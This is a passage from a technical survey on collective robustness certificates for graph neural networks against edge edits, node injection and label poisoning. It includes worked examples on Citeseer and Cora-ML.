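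The collective program stays almost the same, with $\sum_u w_u^{(n)} b_u \ge \eta_n t_n$ as the condition for changing target $n$. For smoothed networks, the 2021 method is the special case in which every node's weight is either zero or a single shared value. Suppose there are two clusters of 50 targets with the weights above, and the attacker has four edits. Three edits in one cluster are enough to void the guarantees of its 50 targets, so separate certificates cover none of the 100 targets. Voiding both clusters would take a combined weight of $2 \times 2.83 = 5.67$, and each edit contributes $1.18 + 0.15 = 1.33$. Four edits contribute only $5.32$, so at least 50 predictions remain guaranteed.

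Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on attribute changes with APPNP on Citeseer, using five clusters. Localised smoothing gave better combinations of accuracy and certified budget than ordinary smoothing, especially for deletions, and in some cases accuracy was more than seven percentage points higher. Localised smoothing used 100,000 copies per cluster, while ordinary smoothing used 500,000.

However, having to split the samples can outweigh the benefit. In tests on image segmentation with 15 regions, ordinary smoothing usually did better when it used the same total number of samples. The analyst also has to guess in advance which parts of the graph matter to which targets. Assuming that nearby nodes matter most worked on Citeseer, but it may not suit every network.

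### Injected nodes

An attacker who injects nodes, for example by opening new accounts, also adds edges, so the 2021 method does not apply. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* again limits the attacker's reach by capping the number of edges at each injected node. The injected nodes may have any attributes, and their edges are variables in the optimization program.

The certificate applies to a smoothed classifier whose random copies delete each edge with probability $p_e$ and each node with probability $p_n$. A message from an injected node gets through a path of $\ell$ edges with probability at most $s^\ell$, where $s = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. If $c_n$ is the gap between the top two classes' vote shares at target $n$, the prediction is safe when

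$$\sum_{\text{paths}} -\log(1 - s^\ell) \;<\; -\log\!\Big(1 - \frac{c_n}{2}\Big).$$

With $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_n = 0.8$, $s$ is 0.02. A direct edge adds 0.0202 to the left side and a two-edge path adds 0.0004. If the vote is unanimous, the right side is 0.69, so the attacker needs 35 direct edges to void the guarantee at one target. An attacker who injects 140 nodes with four edges each has 560 edges, enough for 16 such targets.

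Two-edge paths complicate the program because a message can pass from one injected node through another, and the program then multiplies two unknown edges. A standard relaxation replaces each such product with a new variable, which adds about $\rho^2$ variables per target for $\rho$ injected nodes. A second version first adds up each injected node's edges to other injected nodes and needs only about $\rho$ variables per target. The next table gives the certified share of 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified nodes on Citeseer for the noise rates above, averaged over five selections.

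| Injected nodes | Separate certificates | Standard relaxation | Second relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 50 | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| 100 | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| 140 | 0% | 73% | 81% |

The loss of 19 targets at 140 injected nodes is close to the rough count of 16. The abstract describes this case as injecting 5% of the graph's size, but 140 is 6.6% of Citeseer's 2,110 nodes. The second relaxation took about a minute. Separate certificates do better at 20 injected nodes, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the higher number. Computing both adds little work because they use the same sampled votes.

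The method covers nodes injected after training, although Gosch and colleagues describe it as a poisoning certificate. The linear programs handle only two message-passing steps, because longer paths involve products of more unknown edges.

### Edits that conflict

All of these programs measure how much the attacker changes near each target, but they do not check whether the changes are compatible. If one prediction changes only when a certain edge is present and another only when it is absent, no single graph changes both, but the 2021 program may still count both as lost.

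An exact collective certificate accounts for such conflicts. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, computed one for an attacker who flips training labels. They analyse networks of infinite width, for which training is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, a classifier whose solutions satisfy a known set of conditions. A mixed-integer program includes those conditions as constraints and searches for the single set of flipped labels that changes the most predictions.

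On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 training labels, separate certificates guaranteed none of the predictions once the attacker could flip four labels. At that budget, the collective certificate still guaranteed more than 40% of a random sample of 50 predictions for each graph network compared. A flipped label can affect every prediction because it changes the weights that all nodes share. The attacker is still constrained because the flips that do the most damage to one prediction are not the worst ones for another.

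The choice of certificate can also change which network looks best. With two flipped labels, APPNP had the highest certified accuracy when Sabanayagam and colleagues checked each node separately, but a GCN without ReLUs had the highest share of nodes certified together.

Gosch and colleagues say this exact method is limited to 100 to 200 training labels. They cite a 2026 extension by Mohgaonkar and colleagues that reaches image datasets with some loss of accuracy but does not cover graphs. Their own voting certificates check one node at a time. A poisoned label corrupts the same part's vote for every node, so the attacker has to choose one set of parts to corrupt for the whole graph. A collective count could make use of this constraint.
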